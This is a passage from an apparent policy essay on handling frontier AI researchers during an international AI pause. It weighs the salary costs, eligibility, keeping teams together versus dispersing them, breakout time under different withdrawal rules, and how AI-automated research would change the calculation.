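|---|---|---|
| All researchers at the leading companies | 5,000 | $5 billion |
| Those a pause might idle | 3,300 | $3.3 billion |
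| Idled people left after 1,700 find other work | 1,600 | $1.6 billion |
| The core group | 150 | $150 million |

Even the largest annual bill is about 1% of what the world's AI chips would have cost at the end of 2025, at the price per H100 that Scher and colleagues give. Over ten years it would total $50 billion, and a legislature might resent paying that to some of the best-paid people in the country. Companies could cover part of it from sales of existing models.

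A public body would need far more money than governments now spend on such work. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, the American AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. At $1 million each, that would pay for 84 engineers and leave nothing for computers. Hiring all 1,600 people without other work would take about nineteen times as much for salaries alone.

MIRI proposes a version of this policy in which the coalition enforcing the pause would fund placements for former AI developers. It describes the placements in one sentence, without specifying salaries, employers or how long a placement would last. MIRI would combine them with the duty not to assist prohibited research, and governments would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to states outside the agreement.

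Whether the placements kept teams together would depend on who received the money. If companies received it, they would probably keep their existing groups. If each engineer received a grant to use at any approved laboratory or university, the groups would gradually mix with other researchers, but inspectors would still know where everybody worked. Individual grants would therefore suit a long pause better. Engineers could also leave a bad employer without losing their income, so they would have less reason to listen to recruiters.

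Deciding who is eligible would be harder. A broad scheme would attract people who had never trained a frontier model, as some of the post-Soviet schemes did, and might even encourage people to join a frontier company just before the pause. A narrow scheme would miss planners like the 60 who disappeared from Los Alamos. Governments could reduce the first problem by fixing the list of eligible people as of a date before negotiations became public, and the second by asking team leaders which people they could not have done without.

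Scher and colleagues cite Project Overcast as a less comfortable precedent for paying experts to serve a state's interests. Through it, the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, partly so that the Soviet Union would not get them. This kept the engineers from the Soviet Union, but Wernher von Braun's group stayed largely together in American employment and built the Redstone missile, which carried nuclear warheads.

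### The argument about reversibility

Supporters of retention can point out that keeping teams together is easier to reverse than letting them disperse. A government that kept its teams for a year and then decided they were dangerous could still reassign their members. But if it let the teams disperse and ten engineers ended up in a state outside the agreement, no later policy would undo what they taught there. This argument is especially strong at the start of a pause, when the engineers' knowledge is newest and the rules for monitoring them are least developed.

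The argument for keeping teams together has two weaknesses. The damage from a retained team could also be irreversible, if its government used it to build the kind of AI the pause was meant to prevent. And most people who leave AI companies would take ordinary jobs in trading, medicine or software. Governments would have to weigh a small risk that some of the many people who leave would spread know-how against the risk that one intact team would restart prohibited work.

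Supporters of dispersal can argue that a cheating government would still have its chips but might lack the people to use them. Other governments could therefore lengthen its breakout time by making sure it had no complete team ready. The draft lets the United States and China limit yearly chip production so that no state can build up spare capacity for a quick breakout, but it has no equivalent limit on teams.

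But a government could often call its own experts back. It would know where most of them lived, and it could pay them well and appeal to their patriotism. Shelton's return suggests that some would need little persuading. A team that had been apart for six months might need only weeks to regroup. Dispersal also wouldn't prevent new teams from forming, and DeepSeek built one mostly from recent graduates. Dispersal would therefore lengthen breakout time only a little at first, and more as people forgot what they knew, retired or lost interest.

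How much this delay matters depends on the withdrawal rules. Finke would let a state leave after four months' notice, so a team that needed six months to regroup would slow that state down. Under MIRI's plan, a state that withdrew would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its AI chips and other relevant assets. If it complied, the six months needed to regroup would add no further delay. Dispersal would then matter mainly if a government broke the rules without warning.

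The two policies can be partly combined. A company could keep a pretraining researcher as a safety specialist while the data engineer from the same team moved to a hospital and the infrastructure engineer joined the verification body. All three would have good jobs and known employers, but they would no longer work together.

Dispersing a team would be less effective if its former members met every weekend, and a government determined to cheat could keep a secret list of people to recall. Inspectors could at least check whether a company still employed a complete set of specialists from an old training team.

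### How length, trust and automation change the answer

If everyone expected a pause to end within a year, breaking up teams would cause large losses and add little breakout time. Companies would presumably keep most of their staff without being asked. However, Finke warns that developers who were confident that nobody would renew the agreement could spend its last months preparing to train. Teams that had stayed together would prepare faster. Paid leave would suit those months, provided that the engineers really stopped work.

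In a pause of five or ten years, companies could not keep teams intact just by paying salaries. If each member of a ten-person team had a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all ten were still there would be 35% after one year and 12% after two. A company could replace the people who left, but only by teaching newcomers how to train frontier models. Governments that wanted the skill to fade could let companies keep their remaining experts but forbid them to teach successors how to do prohibited work. Governments that expected to allow frontier training again one day would want at least some successors, perhaps within an international body where no state controlled the whole team.

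A pause of several decades would outlast most engineers' careers. By its end, whether teams had stayed together or dispersed would matter less than whether anyone had taught a new generation of engineers.

If rival governments let auditors into each other's companies, they could treat retained teams as insurance against the agreement's collapse. Without that access, they might see the same teams as preparation for breaking it, as American analysts partly saw Iraq's regrouped nuclear staff. Low trust would therefore make dispersal more valuable but also harder to agree on, because each government would fear that the other had kept a hidden team.

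The two sides could reduce their teams in matched steps. For example, each could move a tenth of its training staff to the joint technical body every six months and let the other interview them. If one side stopped, the other could stop too, with an unmatched loss of at most a tenth of its staff. This would still favour a country with many capable engineers outside its best-known companies, because nobody would count those engineers.

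The argument for breaking up teams assumes that a prohibited project needs many experienced people. If AI systems could do most of the research, one or two might be enough, and the chance that at least one person leaves would matter more than the chance that ten do. In the examples above, the chance of at least one departure is 14% if people leave only as whole teams and 78% or 99% if they decide alone. More capable AI could therefore make the same calculation favor keeping teams together.

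This would hold only until AI systems could run a training project with hardly any expert help. After that, $5 billion a year would do more good if spent on guarding models and inspecting chips than on salaries for engineers who used to train models.
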